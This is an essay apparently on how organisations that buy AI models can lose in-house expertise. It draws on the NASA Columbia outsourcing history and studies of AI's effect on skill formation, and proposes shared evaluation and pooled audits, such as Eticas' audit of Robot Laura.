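In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the accident partly to changes NASA had made in the 1990s to save money. In 1996 the agency gave much of the work of running the shuttle, including many safety inspections, to a single contractor, United Space Alliance.

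Between 1993 and 2002, the number of NASA's own employees working on the shuttle fell from 3,781 to 1,718, a drop of 55%. The contractors' workforce shrank by 40%, so the number of contractor workers for each NASA employee rose from about seven to about nine. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

NASA had assumed that it could safely employ fewer safety staff because contractors would take on more of the responsibility. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this assumption faulty and found that the cuts had reduced NASA's oversight of its contractors just as the agency was relying more on their engineering judgement.

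Part of the hazard analysis also stopped being done after the work moved between companies. United Space Alliance passed it to Boeing, and by 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing to consider the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing analysed individual subsystems instead. Such an analysis can easily miss a hazard like foam from a tank hitting a wing, because different people look after the two parts.

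José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, was among those who objected. In 1995 he wrote to President Clinton about plans to stop having government and contractor engineers check each other's work, which he called the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. By early 2000, NASA's leaders accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far and announced that they would hire several hundred people. But the shuttle programme had slightly fewer NASA employees in 2002 than in 2000.

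Outsourcing was only one of several causes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed tight budgets, pressure to keep to the launch schedule, and a culture in which managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA still had engineers who worried about the strike on Columbia, but managers saw no need for pictures of the damage and didn't authorise them.

The Challenger accident is even stronger evidence that in-house expertise is not enough. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold, and a NASA manager repeatedly challenged them. An intelligent customer has to be able to recognise when its contractor is right.

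The board wanted safety engineers to have as much say as programme managers and to be independent of them. Larkfield could do this by letting its clinical safety lead block a release and by having that person report to someone who isn't responsible for sales. The safety lead also has to see blocking a bad release as part of the job. Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed would not have seen it that way.

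### Two ways to lose a skill

An organisation can lose expertise because it buys models, or because its staff let AI do their work. The two often happen together but don't have to. If Larkfield buys its model but its clinicians check hundreds of notes by hand, the clinicians will stay good at spotting errors. A laboratory that trains its own models could lose that skill if its staff had AI agents write every test and read every result.

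In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete a learning task with or without AI, then tested them all without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group in this experiment scored 17% lower on the test (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster at the task. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical person in the AI group did worse than about 77% of the other group.

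The trial was small. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, or from slight to very large. The trial also measured how well people learned something new. It can't show whether an experienced tester who uses AI for three years gets worse at a job they already know, or whether developers make up the difference later.

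Participants who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%. It wrongly gives the 17% as the result for people who delegated their coding, but that figure is the average effect of having AI, however participants used it. Because participants chose how to use the AI, the comparison between styles of use is weaker evidence than the main result. People who ask about concepts may already be more interested in learning. The paper attributes the trial to Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so is unlikely to have wanted the main finding.

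Other studies suggest something similar. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor worked well. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

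AI can also help people learn if they do the work themselves. In another trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

None of these studies measures whether organisations lose expertise because they buy their models. They compare people who use AI with people who don't, regardless of who built it. The NASA case is more relevant, but it is a single case from another industry, and budget cuts coincided with the outsourcing. It is reasonable to expect a company with no model builders to understand models less well, but this evidence can't show how much less, or whether this makes its products more dangerous.

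The two causes call for different precautions. If staff are losing skills because AI does their work, Larkfield can have clinicians mark a sample of notes before they see the judge model's output, and have new engineers trace a few faults by hand. If the company is losing its understanding of how models work, an engineer could occasionally fine-tune a small open-weight model to see how its behaviour changes with the data. More manual checking won't help much with this second problem.

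A shortage of beginners could make both problems worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data showing that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. AI may not be the only reason for the decline. Senior testers learned by doing junior work, so companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually have to find their experts elsewhere.

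### How much expertise to keep

There is a strong case for leaving most of the work to suppliers. A large supplier employs people who study only refusals or only hostile instructions, and they see failures reported by thousands of customers. If they fix the model's tendency to drop negations, every customer gets the fix. If 2,000 companies each spent ten working days on a workaround instead, they would spend 20,000 days on a problem that a team at the supplier might solve in a few weeks.

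A small company may not be able to keep good specialists anyway. Larkfield could hire one machine-learning researcher, who would have no colleagues to learn from and would probably leave for a laboratory. Outsourcing can also save a lot of money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes an estimate that NASA's contract with United Space Alliance saved more than $1 billion in its first six years, though this was less than its supporters had promised.

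A buyer without expertise can't tell a good supplier from a bad one, so it will choose on price, reputation and the quality of the demonstration. Suppliers then have less reason to spend money on anything that buyers can't see, and a careful supplier may lose business to a cheaper one. Buyers also need expertise after the purchase. A supplier can repair a model centrally for every customer at once, but a bad update spreads just as quickly, and someone at each company has to notice that it has made things worse for that company's users.

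Each argument is right about a different task. The supplier should find out why the model drops negations and fix the problem. Larkfield should decide how many dropped negations it will accept and count them in its own product. Larkfield has little reason to learn the supplier's job, but if it can't do its own, it can't benefit from choosing a better supplier.

ONR suggests considering how scarce a contractor's skill is, how much knowledge of the site the work requires, and how easily the licensee could find a replacement. This gives Larkfield a good reason to keep the people who know its templates and clinics, since nobody else has that knowledge. It can hire an outside specialist to test for hostile instructions, because several firms offer this. A company of Larkfield's size could probably manage with a clinician, an engineer and a part-time statistician, provided somebody can stand in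 for each of them.

### Sharing the work of evaluation

Even that may be too much for a small charity or a district hospital. Many buyers of the same model are asking the same questions, so they could share some of the work of answering them.

One long-established example is the Aerospace Corporation, a separate non-commercial organisation with about 2,200 technical staff that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It follows each launch from design until after the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and their payloads may have differed in other ways, so the checks may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the arrangement lets many projects share expertise that none of them could maintain alone.

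Companies that make clinical assistants could do something similar with test cases. If ten of them each recorded 300 consultations, with the patients' consent, had clinicians list what people said about every condition, and pooled the results, each company would have 3,000 labelled consultations after labelling only 300. Each would still have to run them through its own product and check the saved notes, because the shared cases alone can't reveal faults in one company's template.

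If the pooled cases became public, suppliers might train on them, perhaps by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. The companies should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. Each company should also keep writing its own tests, or all ten products could share the same blind spots.

Customers could also share the cost of auditing the supplier. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or $7,500 to $15,000 each if 40 customers split it. The customers' combined bargaining power may matter more than the saving, because a supplier can easily refuse access to one customer that pays €30,000 a year but takes a bigger risk if it refuses 40 of them at once.

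Public institutes can examine models that no customer could examine alone, but few are set up to help with ordinary products. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the AI safety institutes focus on the most advanced models and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not monitor deployed systems. Only two of the eleven members of the institutes' international network, Kenya and Singapore, are in what the paper calls the Global South (Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia).

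Buyers in those regions have particularly little help. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems there in the past ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. When Amnesty International tried to audit a system used by the Indian state of Telangana, it was refused access and could publish only its method and human rights findings.

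The paper argues that the main obstacle is a lack of money rather than skill, because auditors will appear once somebody pays for audits. Its authors have an interest in this conclusion, since Eticas does such work, but their record gives it some support. With funding from German development aid, Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found practical improvements for every one. It published the method as an open guide, so other teams can reuse its questions and templates. But these were brief assessments of willing developers, most of them at an early stage, and a reluctant supplier would be a harder test.

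A government that can't pressure a foreign supplier may be able to get help from whoever finances the project. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Eticas analyzed 2,874 records supplied by the developer and found that the system was most likely to underestimate the risk for younger women. It advised warning hospital staff about this. A development bank could make such an audit a condition of every loan for an AI system.

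A condition requiring an audit should also require its publication. The institutions that commissioned the audit of the child-protection system received the report in March 2020 and never released it. Eticas doesn't know whether anyone followed its advice, and assumes that the system is still scoring children. Another government considering a similar system could not have learned from the report. Even when an audit is published, the buyer needs someone who can read it and act on it, such as a hospital employee who can change how nurses respond when Robot Laura gives a young woman a low score.
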